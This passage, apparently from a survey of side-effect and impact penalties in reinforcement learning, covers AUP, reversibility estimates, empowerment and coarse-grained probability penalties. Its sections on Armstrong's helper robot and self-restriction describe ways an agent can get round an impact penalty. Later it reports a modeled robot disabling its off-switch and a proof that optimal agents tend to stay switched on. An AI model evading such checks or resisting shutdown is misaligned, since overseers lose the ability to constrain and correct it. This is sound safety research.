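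The case for a learned penalty therefore rests mostly on the task with spawners, where the state-change agent wandered erratically and AUP cut side effects by more than half while earning more reward than PPO. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single task, and the agents had something of a head start because they trained on the easy creation levels for their first 2 million steps before encountering a spawner.

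Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on the easy creation task and then applied them unchanged to the other three, which is good practice. Because the 27.8 percent comes from the task they tuned on, the other figures, from 39 to about 75 percent, are probably a better guide to how the method performs on a new task.

The random-pixel version left side effects unchanged on one task and halved them on another, which suggests that even an uninformative auxiliary reward can sometimes be enough to reduce them. But its penalty weight was 0.001, while the encoder version's final weight was 0.1, and the two rewards have different scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the encoder contributed.

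### What happened when the settings changed

Turner and colleagues varied the settings on the easy creation task. AUP had needed about five auxiliary rewards on one gridworld level, but in SafeLife it did well with one and worse with four or eight.

The description of the test makes this result difficult to use. The encoder's output remained a single number while the count of auxiliary rewards changed. Taken literally, this means the extra rewards could only have repeated that number, perhaps rescaled. The test would then have varied how many Q-networks learned the same goal, and provided little evidence about whether a penalty should cover several different goals.

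Turner and colleagues also tested larger encodings, with 4, 16 or 64 numbers per picture, and used a random weighted sum of those numbers as the auxiliary reward. Side effects generally increased with the size of the encoding, and the Q-networks learned these rewards more slowly. Turner and colleagues presume that this left the auxiliary Q-function poorly learned. If so, the richer goal made the penalty worse because the agent couldn't estimate the goal's value. A conference reviewer objected that the experiment can't show whether a larger encoding is a worse measure of impact or a perfectly good one that the network failed to learn. Training the larger versions for longer would have helped to settle this.

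Side effects also tended to increase as the number of training levels rose from 8 to 16 to 32, and then to a new level for every episode. With a one-number encoding, reward fell too. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number can't describe so many different levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisy. In line with that, a 16-number encoding looked promising when every level was new, reducing side effects without lowering the reward.

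With a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Errors in the Q-network may have contributed, since they add to the expected penalty for every action except doing nothing. Overman and Bayati write that AUP's main limitations include having no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target and no guarantees on how often the agent will violate that target.

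### Why did one meaningless goal work?

Turner and colleagues give the same explanation as for the gridworld results, that the values of different goals rise and fall together. If so, almost any random goal should work reasonably well. The results with random pixels support this on the task with spawners, but barely on easy removal.

They also suggest that the penalty may have acted as reward shaping, which is extra reward that happens to guide an agent towards its task. On the easy creation task, the AUP agent started on the task 1.1 million steps late but had caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million. An agent that learns its task faster makes fewer aimless moves, so it would break fewer patterns even if the penalty did not measure impact.

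Episode lengths allow a rough check. With spawners, AUP's episodes were 67 percent as long as PPO's and had 39 percent of the side effects, so a good part of the reduction could reflect less time on the board. Shorter episodes can't explain the reduction on the creation task with more green cells, where AUP had 63 percent of PPO's side effects even though its episodes averaged about 780 steps and PPO's 472. Shaping probably explains some of the reduction on some tasks, but not all of it. A control agent with a penalty from an untrained Q-network would have been informative, but the experiment didn't include one.

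The experiment did not test the penalty's accuracy, because with billions of states there were no exact auxiliary values available to compare with the network's estimates. It shows that agents trained on this penalty behaved better, but a badly calibrated penalty that discourages rash moves in general could produce much the same results.

### How far the 2020 result reaches

In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In the part of the sweep where every episode took place in a new level, every AUP setting had fewer side effects than PPO over the last 100 episodes. This makes testing on the training levels less of a concern, but these runs cover only the easy creation task.

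Results also depended a good deal on which levels were in the set. On the easy creation task, with the same default settings, AUP had 27.8 percent of PPO's side effects in the main comparison and just over half in the sweep, which used its own sets of levels and averaged the final episodes differently. Since two measurements of one method on one task differed by a factor of nearly two, smaller differences between methods deserve little weight. Another reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission had noticed how much the curves for the various methods overlapped.

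The scoring counted only green cells, so the published scores don't show whether the AUP agent left yellow cells alone. It has less incentive than the state-change agent to clear them, because AUP doesn't reward an agent for restoring the starting state.

The method relies on a no-op action and a long period of random exploration, but a third reviewer pointed out that realistic settings may have no obvious no-op and that the exploration may be impractical. Turner and colleagues also note that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training and may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

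Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested SafeLife agents on 100 levels kept out of training. They trained a separate "safe" agent only to avoid side effects, then penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could guide a main agent on another without further training, and the results were competitive with subtracting the impact penalty directly. This is encouraging for transfer but provides little evidence about learned penalties, because the safe agent learned from an impact signal that the game supplied at every step. Miret and colleagues also used scores on the test levels to pick the best version of each agent, so the reported results probably overstate performance somewhat.

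### Learning what can't be undone

AUP needs auxiliary goals, a no-op and a Q-function. Another line of work tries to learn directly whether an action is reversible. According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, this is difficult because judging whether an action can be undone requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent lacks a good enough model.

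In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use the order of events to estimate whether a change is reversible. In recordings of a room, for example, pictures with a broken vase always come after pictures with a whole one, while pictures of an open and a closed door come in either order. The researchers train a network on shuffled pairs of observations from the same recording to predict which came first. If the network predicts the order with very high confidence, they treat the change as irreversible.

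The mathematics behind this is short. Let $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following policy π ever returns to state $s$ after taking action $a$ there. Let $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that $s$ comes after the state the action leads to, given that both occur in a recording. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi_\pi(s,a)$$

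An action the agent always manages to undo scores at least 0.5, and a score near zero means the agent almost never undoes the action.

But an agent that never returns to a state may still be able to. An agent that always walks from the kitchen to the hall and never back produces the same evidence as one that has fallen down a well. If the policy takes every action with a probability of at least $\rho$, and a given action can be undone with certainty in $K$ steps, the score is provably at least $\rho^K/2$. In one of the paper's examples, pushing a box against a wall in the puzzle game Sokoban takes 17 moves to undo. Even for an agent that picks among four moves uniformly at random, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion. So the guarantee can't distinguish a long detour from permanent damage, and the method has to rely on the network generalizing from shorter cases. The network seems to have done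 so in Sokoban, where its estimates were highly accurate.

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimates in two ways. The first is an impact penalty, subtracted from the reward when a step looks too hard to reverse. In a small world called Turf, where grass turns brown if the agent steps on it, an agent without the penalty cut across the grass, while an agent with it kept to the stone path. In Sokoban, the penalized agent learned to consistently solve every level in a set of 1,000 and beat the same agent without a penalty. Getting stuck less often helps the agent solve Sokoban levels, so this result doesn't show that the agent would avoid damaging things it doesn't need for its task.

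The second method blocks hard-to-reverse actions instead of penalizing them. The agent draws another action whenever the first one's estimated reversibility falls below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.2, an agent learned the Turf task without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. The reversibility estimates came from recordings of a random agent, which had already spoiled grass while being recorded. On a long version of the pole-balancing task Cartpole, blocking let even a random policy balance the pole seemingly without limit, while two standard learning agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The random agent's recordings used to learn the Cartpole estimates averaged only 20 steps.

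These are good results for a signal that is so easy to compute. However, the penalty version has a weakness that could not appear in the Turf and Sokoban tests, where only the agent acts. It scores pairs of consecutive observations without comparing them to a baseline, so it penalizes irreversible changes no matter who causes them and gives the agent a reason to keep the sushi from the customer.

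Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, argue that the classifier can mislabel actions if the agent's behaviour is nearly deterministic, that its fixed time window misses slow reversals, and that one threshold can't suit every situation. They replace it with a running record of how often the agent returned to each state within $K$ steps of taking each action there. With this record, the agent fell off a cliff over 99.8 percent less often in one standard toy task, and a taxi made at least 99.9 percent fewer illegal moves in another.

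Little of this seems to be due to the learned penalty. The method also returns the agent to its previous state whenever a step turns out much worse than expected, and the paper's own tests, which removed one component at a time, showed that this rollback was the critical part. Rollback is possible in a simulator, which can restore an earlier state at will, but a robot that could do the same wouldn't need to worry about irreversible effects. The new estimate also still measures whether the agent did return to an earlier state rather than whether it could, so every step will look irreversible when an agent walks straight to its goal.

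### An agent with thirty random goals

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes the most recent agent in this line and tests it in six gridworlds of up to 35 squares. The levels are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal. Vats may be in its way, and sometimes one of them has a person inside.

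The "self-imagination" is a set of 30 Q-functions, each for a different random reward, as in early AUP, rather than a simulator. The agent updates them from its real steps. Its side-effect penalty is the average loss in value across them. A second term estimates how the action changes the other person's prospects by putting that person's position into the same Q-functions. The agent learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal because it can fall into one too, and then stays there until the episode ends.

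The table gives the share of vats left intact and of people rescued, averaged over the last 100 training episodes.

| Level and outcome | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With concern for the other person | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat in the way, nobody inside: intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| C-shaped level, nobody inside: intact | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
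| Vat in the way, person inside: rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Rescue needs a detour: intact | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |
| Rescue needs a detour: rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The first row is about as clear a success as a learned penalty has had. The third row shows a drawback. With the penalty alone, the agent walks around the vat and leaves the person in it, because an impact penalty treats a vat the same whether or not somebody is trapped inside. The designers fixed this here by adding a term for the person's interests.

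With the penalty, the agent still smashed about a third of the vats in the C-shaped level, although the example path published for that level shows it smashing none. If this result is an average of six runs, as in the main comparison, the 0.666 share left intact may mean that the penalty worked in some runs and failed in others. In the detour level, the share left intact was slightly lower when the penalty was added to the concern for the other person than with that concern alone.

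The agent's update rule would cause trouble in a less predictable world. Instead of ordinary Q-learning, this agent uses

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow \max\big[\,Q_i(s,a),\; R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\,\big]$$

so an estimate can go up and never down. That is fine if an action always has the same result and the estimates start low, as seems to be the case in these levels. But suppose knocking a vase breaks it nine times in ten. The first time the vase survives, the agent stores the value of a world with a whole vase, and no later breakage will lower it. For any auxiliary reward that depends on the vase, the penalty for knocking it disappears for good.

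### What learning costs, and a missing experiment

Krakovna and colleagues computed their future-task reward both exactly and from learned values, which helps show how much damage the learning itself does. The learned version did worse on every level both could handle, but part of that gap may come from other differences. The learned agents used a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and their penalty weight had to preserve only 90 percent of the task reward, while the exact agents had to keep all of it.

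The same experiments include a rare test of a learned baseline. The agent predicted what would happen if it did nothing from what it remembered following the no-op, and in states where it had never tried the no-op, it assumed that nothing would change. This worked about as well as an exact baseline. With learned values, adding the baseline reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. These levels were an easy test because nothing in them except the conveyor belt moves unless the agent moves it, so the assumption that nothing would change was nearly always right, whereas it would nearly always be wrong in a kitchen with people in it.

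None of these agents computes its penalty from an explicit learned simulator. Wainwright and Eckersley suggested in 2019 that an agent could learn an approximate simulation of its environment, as MuZero does, and use it to estimate side effects more fully. No published experiment seems to have tested this, and no one appears to have independently replicated the 2020 AUP results.

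## Penalties on power, estimated by the agent itself

The experiments with learned penalties mostly counted damage to things like cells, vases and grass. AUP also penalizes an agent for gaining power (the ability to achieve a wide range of goals), because an agent with a badly specified goal can do more harm when it has more power. Training an agent on a task doesn't discourage it from gaining power. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy under which the agent stays switched on and keeps its options open.

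Given a distribution $D$ over reward functions, an agent's power in state $s$ is the best it could do from there, averaged over $D$:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would collect under $R$ by acting as well as possible. The formula leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. Suppose each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can move to any of $k$ states in one step and stay there. Its power is then $k/(k+1)$, the average value of the highest of those $k$ rewards. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 0.5, and an agent with nine states to choose from has 0.9.

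If a designer draws AUP's auxiliary rewards from $D$, the average of their Q-values is an estimate of power, apart from constants. AUP takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, so the penalty is at least as large as any change in that average. The penalty can also be positive when power stays the same, for example if an action makes half the goals easier and the other half equally harder. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues used only one auxiliary reward, which is a single sample from $D$.

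### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure that uses no goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, state it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t^n \mid s_t)} I\big(a_t^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t\big)$$

where $a_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that knowing the actions tells an observer about the state $n$ steps later. If an agent has four buttons and each opens a different room, its empowerment is 2 bits. If two of them open the same room, it is 1.58 bits, and if every button opens a room at random, it is zero. A designer doesn't have to choose a distribution of goals, but does have to choose $n$ and a description of the state, and can't give some outcomes more weight than others.

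Empowerment is difficult to compute because it requires a search over distributions of action sequences. Many researchers therefore use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and uses the actions chosen by the agent's actual policy. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the actions, so an agent that always does the same thing has an effective empowerment of zero, even if it controls a power station. A penalty on an agent's own effective empowerment would reward it for being predictable rather than for having less power.

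### Power the agent has not learned to use

AUP keeps the maximum, since its penalty uses the value of the optimal policy for each auxiliary reward. A learning agent has only the policies it has learned, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of what they achieve is at most the optimal value. Any shortfall would cancel in the penalty if it were the same after every action, but it tends to be largest when an action gives the agent something new.

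Suppose someone offers a robot a key card, which it can only take now. The auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with the robot in a storeroom, and γ is 0.9. The storeroom is 20 steps away by the open route and 3 steps away through a door that the card unlocks. The robot's auxiliary policy learned to reach the storeroom without a card, so it always takes the open route.

| Auxiliary policy | Value after taking the card | Value after doing nothing | Difference |
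|---|---|---|---|
| As learned, always takes the open route | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Optimal, uses the card | 6.56 | 1.09 | 5.47 |

The robot takes the card without a penalty, although taking it makes the goal six times as valuable. If the robot later learns what the card does, its auxiliary value jumps. Under stepwise inaction it still gets no penalty for the card, because it has the card whether it acts or waits. The robot gained power by learning, which isn't one of the actions the penalty compares. The original inaction baseline handles this case better because the robot never took the card in that baseline. The gap in auxiliary value therefore appears as soon as the robot learns to use the card and lasts until the robot gives it back.

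In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues froze the auxiliary Q-network before the agent began learning its task, so under any baseline the network's estimates couldn't reflect what the agent learned afterward. An agent trained this way could learn to use a tool for its task while its auxiliary Q-values still assigned the tool no value.

### Gains on top of earlier gains

AUP divides its penalty by the total of the no-op values. This total grows with the agent's power, so the same increase in power is penalized less when the agent is already powerful. Once the robot has learned to use the card, the total rises from 1.09 to 6.56, and a further gain of 1 gets a penalty of 0.15 instead of 0.91.

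This favours gradual growth. If an agent raises all its auxiliary values by 10 percent in each of 24 steps, they end up almost ten times as high, and the penalties add up to 2.4 before multiplying by λ. The same rise in a single step would get a penalty of 8.8. Dividing by the starting values instead would make the total penalty the same in both cases, but if the agent underestimated those values, every later penalty would be too large.

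Another proposal divides the gain by what the agent would lose by pausing for one step. For the auxiliary goal's best action, this ratio is always 1, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the agent gets stronger. In the example, taking the card gains 5.47 and pausing would lose 5.47. But once the robot has the card and is three steps from the storeroom, moving one step closer gains 0.73 and pausing would lose 0.73, so the robot gets the same penalty for an ordinary step as for taking the card.

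### Armstrong's second robot

An agent can also keep its own auxiliary values unchanged while giving power to something it builds. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works through an example in a gridworld where the agent predicts everything correctly.

A robot receives its task reward when any robot first steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is 1, given when any robot first steps on a red button. Its value is therefore γ raised to the number of moves needed to reach the red button, which is eight at the start. A narrow corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, while a long, winding corridor stays well away from it. The robot can assemble three parts lying beside it into a second robot with the same abilities.

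The first case is the inaction baseline with a penalty on gains only. At γ = 0.9, the red button is worth 0.43 at the start. If the robot walked down the narrow corridor to stand next to the red button, that value would rise to 0.9 and the penalty would be 0.47 times λ, so with a large enough λ the robot takes the long way. Alternatively, it can stay where it is, build the second robot, and program that robot to go down the narrow corridor. The penalty stays at zero as the second robot passes the red button, because the first robot is still eight moves from the button.

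This works only if the builder gives up control. If it could shout "go south!" and the second robot would obey, the builder would be more able to get the red button pressed, and the penalty would include that increase. The second robot can't press the red button either, because the auxiliary value would rise as it approached, since the builder would only have to wait. Armstrong concludes that building a helper replaces a limit on what the agent could do with a weaker limit on what actually happens.

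Even that weaker limit disappears under stepwise inaction. The builder programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves the builder's task. Switching it on doesn't change how soon the builder could reach the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the builder does nothing, which is never penalized, so the penalty doesn't restrict what the second robot does.

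Rollouts help if the agent does nothing throughout them. The helper robot it built then can't tell the simulated future from the real one, because the agent does nothing in both, so the helper has to behave in reality as it does in the simulation. Armstrong made this correction after a commenter found a flaw in an earlier version. A rollout of fixed length probably only delays the problem, though, because an agent that simulates nine steps can program the helper to wait ten.

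Penalties on losses do better, at least with the inaction baseline. In one version of the gridworld, the builder has to give its own legs to the second robot. The builder can then no longer reach the red button, so its auxiliary value falls and it gets a penalty unless the second robot will press the button on request. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, the second robot must also take as long to press the button as the builder originally needed. Armstrong expects a capable agent to be able to build such a robot.

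| Penalty | Effect of building a helper |
|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | Removes the penalty |
| Inaction baseline, gains only | Lets the agent get around the penalty on power |
| Inaction baseline, losses only | Does not get around the penalty |
| Inaction baseline, gains and losses | Gets around it if the helper meets both conditions |
| Differences in many facts about the world | Makes no difference |

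The last row refers to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of tracking billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalizing departures from what they would otherwise have been. This penalty doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, so it doesn't matter who causes a change. Armstrong therefore thinks that the argument is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, whose purpose is to prevent losses. Naiff and Goel add that relative reachability is still affected indirectly, since a powerful enough agent can do a lot of damage while keeping every state reachable. They also point out that an agent could persuade a person to act for it, so it would not need to build anything.

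The helper is one example of a more general weakness in AUP. The auxiliary values depend on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower them by restricting its own later actions. In Armstrong's simplest example, which has no second robot, the robot makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then walk straight past the red button without a penalty for being able to reach it, because it can no longer turn towards it.

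### Replies to the argument

The most obvious reply is that a real penalty would use many auxiliary rewards, which makes it harder for a helper to leave them all unchanged. Armstrong accepts this. But any useful plan will probably have some impact, so the helper only needs to bring the penalty below what the agent would incur by doing the work itself.

A commenter on the essay considered dropping the no-op value from the formula, and found that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter thought the problem was that the formula doesn't distinguish people from helpers, and expected a robust measure to need details of the particular environment, including something like our rules about who is responsible for what. Another commenter replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures had already scaled to complex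 environments. The SafeLife results support the claim about scaling for broken patterns, but Turner and colleagues didn't test whether an agent would build a helper.

A more direct repair uses the task reward as the only auxiliary reward. The penalty then measures the agent's ability to do its task, so the agent can't hide growth in that ability. But this penalty gives the agent no reason to protect a vase that the task doesn't need, and it works directly against the task. It still compares each action with doing nothing, so an agent that has built its helper and then stops moving gets no further penalty.

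Armstrong assumes that the agent knows its best auxiliary policy, but an agent that has to learn its auxiliary values can avoid the penalty more easily. An obedient helper counts as the agent's own power if those values are perfect, but if they are learned, it counts only once the auxiliary policies have learned to give it orders. An agent that has just built or hired a helper won't have trained those policies to do that, so it could keep full control and still get no penalty. But to build Armstrong's more elaborate helpers, an agent must predict in detail how they will react, and one with a poor model would often get that wrong.

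### Measuring people's power instead

Several recent proposals measure the power of the people around the agent, which is closer to what designers want to protect. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe a robot whose only objective is to increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version largely from axioms. A goal $g$ is a set of states a person might want to reach, and $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that they would reach it from $s$ if they wanted to. With the setting they consider natural, the person's power is

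$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^2$$

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, and so can reach any of four possible goals with a probability of one half, has 0 bits. The robot then combines everyone's power, giving more weight to people who have little. In the 2025 version, no gain to one person who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

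The robot's model needs to cover how the world works, which goals people might have and how they would behave if they had each one, but not what anyone currently wants. Modeling their behavior includes modeling how often they make mistakes, what they do out of habit, which norms they follow and what they expect from others. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could also use the measure as a constraint on some other task, by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level. This is close to an impact penalty on losses of power, though they warn that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

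The 2025 objective was tested in one small gridworld, where a locked door separated a person from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves further tests to a companion paper.

### When the model of people is wrong

Several of Heitzig and Potham's results depend on how well people choose, so they can be used to calculate what happens when a robot misjudges this. In one of them, a robot decides how many options $k$ to offer. A person whose rationality is β picks the option they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, and the best number to offer is about $e^\beta - 1$. If β is 2 but the robot's model has 3, the robot offers 19 options when it should offer 6. The person then gets what they want 29 percent of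 the time instead of 60, and has 0.69 bits of power instead of 1.09 (leaving out discounting), while the robot calculates that they have 2.40.

How often the robot should ask for confirmation depends partly on how often people give the wrong order. If they do so 10 percent of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the robot should ask once, which raises a person's discounted chance of getting what they meant from 0.89 to 0.96. A robot that wrongly estimates the error rate at 1 percent would obey immediately, leaving the chance at 0.89.

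The most worrying case is the off-switch. Heitzig and Potham find that their robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, since people would permanently lose its help. If it calculates that people are much more capable with its help than without it, it may disable the pause button too. A robot that underestimates what people can do by themselves could therefore take away their means of correcting it and calculate that this protects them. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" from convenient but inaccurate models, especially models of human behaviour. Their robot favours higher-scoring actions without always choosing the best one, which limits how much it exploits such errors but does not correct them.

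Errors about goals matter too, even though the robot never guesses what a particular person wants. If the list of possible goals leaves out privacy, a loss of privacy doesn't lower anyone's measured power. The sum also weights all goals equally, so access to medicine counts the same as any other goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could learn weights from evidence about people's actual goals, which would bring back some of the uncertainty they wanted to avoid.

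Ellis and colleagues ran the only test with real people. They trained a coding assistant to complete text only as far as a language model could predict it, and to leave the less predictable decisions to the programmer. The language model stands in for a model of the human. In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and they deleted about a quarter less accepted text per suggestion. This is good evidence that the method makes a more pleasant assistant, but the study didn't measure power. The study's predictability threshold also allowed completions with a total probability of only about 6 percent under the language model, so the assistant could still learn to make some real choices for the programmer. Ellis and colleagues tested the method only on competitive programming problems, and other code may be harder to predict.

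Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help a user in 400 randomly generated 5-by-5 grids that also contained a bystander. One kind of assistant maximized the user's effective empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table shows how often the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than under an assistant that acted at random.

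| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user didn't need that space. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant seldom froze the bystander because it assumed the bystander moved at random and planned around those movements. The bystander in these grids actually walked purposefully towards a goal, so if this explanation is right, a false assumption happened to protect the bystander.

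The baseline may also have made the 27 percent look better than it is. The random assistant could freeze the bystander too, so in that row the baseline bystander was already frozen some of the time. Elsewhere, the random assistant may sometimes have helped the bystander by moving boxes. An assistant that did nothing would have been a cleaner comparison.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The assistant needs to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

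## Simplifying the model on purpose, and what happens when it is refined

A better world model would reduce most of the problems described so far, but chaos is an exception. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they affect almost everything, so moving a box across a room can eventually change which storms form on the other side of the world. A crude model does not include these effects, but an accurate one predicts that every action changes nearly everything, so a strict penalty computed from it prevents the agent from acting at all.

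### Cooling a data centre

Two test cases show the difficulty. Both grew out of examples in *low impact*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital.

In the first case, an agent has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, run the fans normally or bring on a new ice age, which would cool the building slightly more efficiently. Running the fans disturbs the air and eventually changes the position of almost every molecule in the atmosphere, as does an ice age. A penalty that measures the movement of molecules is therefore the same for both. The agent brings on the ice age if λ is low and does nothing if λ is high. This is much like the robot whose model had no variable for the vase, except that this agent's model has too much detail rather than too little.

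Doing nothing may not avoid the penalty either. As *low impact* points out, the electrons moving in an agent's circuits while it makes a decision have tiny influences on everything. If that counts as impact, every option gets the maximum penalty, so the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. Lindner and colleagues add that it matters which actions have chaotic effects. A penalty that rules out such actions barely limits the agent if they are all unusual, such as firing a weapon, but stops it from working if they include ordinary movement.

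Averages solve the first case, because normal cooling barely changes a region's average temperature, while an ice age changes it a lot. They aren't enough in the second case. Normal cooling shifts the world's hurricanes around, and the new ones hit empty land. The harmful option sends the same number of hurricanes at industrial countries to stop them emitting the greenhouse gases that make the building harder to cool. The world's total doesn't change, so the penalty has to depend on where the hurricanes go, which normal cooling also changes.

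### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

The billions of facts that Armstrong and Levinstein would track are broad variables, such as the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if all these variables have the same values. This is called coarse-graining. Write $V_w$ for the list of values in world $w$, $X$ for the event that someone turns the AI on, and $\neg X$ for the event that the AI stays off. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any list of values:

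$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

In a simplified world, one hurricane forms each season and strikes one of ten coasts, nine empty and one industrial. With the agent off, each coast has a 10 percent chance of being hit. Normal cooling changes which coast the hurricane strikes, but the agent can't foresee how, so it still gives each coast 10 percent. If the agent steers the hurricane to the industrial coast, that coast's probability rises from 10 percent to 100 percent.

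| Agent's choice | Chance that two simulated histories differ | Penalty $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cool normally | 0.9 | 0 |
| Steer the hurricane at the industrial coast | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If an agent simulates one history with its action and one without it, it will find different coasts in the two histories nine times in ten, whether or not it steers. It can distinguish steering from not steering only by comparing probabilities.

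In an earlier essay, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong insists that the agent estimate each probability first and then subtract. If it estimates the difference directly, it will reason that the hurricane must end up somewhere else, though it has no idea where, and conclude that the difference is large. One formula that Naiff and Goel offer for the same idea can lead to the same mistake. It takes the largest difference between the features of two uncertain futures and then averages it, so if the agent draws the two futures independently, normal cooling scores 0.9 again.

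The everyday meaning of the butterfly effect encourages the confusion. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, quotes a standard description that compares two particular histories: a butterfly in Argentina flaps its wings and a tornado follows in Texas, while an identical world without the butterfly has no such storm. *Does butterfly affect?*, an essay by a complexity scientist, argues that it is better to compare whole ranges of possible worlds, and that one butterfly normally shifts the range by less than the background noise does. Some readers objected that the butterfly still causes the storm in a valid sense. The designer of an impact penalty can accept both claims and choose the quantity that distinguishes running a harmless fan from steering a hurricane.

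### Choosing the variables

The agent estimates the probabilities of the billions of variables itself, so nobody has to measure them. The variables can also be defined roughly. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein would define the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. If the exchange no longer exists, the wire carries noise, and the comparison still works. But designers have to leave out any variable tied directly to whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity use would always reveal this, while the whole county's use might not.

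They expect every added variable to make it harder for an agent to gain power unnoticed, but their formula, read literally, makes it easier. With ten independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way, there are 1,024 possible lists of values, each with a probability of about 0.001. An agent that forces one variable to "yes" doubles the probability of half the lists and rules out the others, so no list's probability changes by more than about 0.001. With billions of variables, the penalty would be almost zero. They do say softer versions of the formula could work. The simplest repair is probably to compare the probabilities for each variable separately and take the largest change, which is 0.5 here.

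Broad variables also differ in how much people care about them. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. The planets' orbits are about as broad as variables get, so breadth alone doesn't identify the variables that matter.

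*low impact* discusses whether counting only foreseeable effects would allow an agent to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. If the poison kills one random person in a city of a million, each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in a million, but one more person is certain to die. To catch this harm, the penalty has to measure total deaths rather than each resident's risk. In the example of the steered hurricanes, the total stays the same, so the harm appears only in variables for particular places. The designer therefore needs variables for both totals and particular places, and has to guess in advance which harms will appear in which.

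A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* raised a more basic objection, that the agent might use nanotechnology on a huge scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the broad variables back onto the path they would have taken without the agent. Another commenter replied that the task reward has an upper limit and the agent can always do nothing, so it would never accept a penalty larger than that limit. This reply works if the measure reliably gives such a project a large penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to whatever values it liked, but they intend the measure to stop an agent before it has that much control.

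### How long does ignorance help?

In the hurricane example, normal cooling gets no penalty only because the agent can't predict its effect. Armstrong and Levinstein note in passing that an AI's limitations make their approach easier, since the less precisely the AI can predict an outcome, the closer the two probabilities are likely to be. The uncertainty hides small accidental effects but not large deliberate ones.

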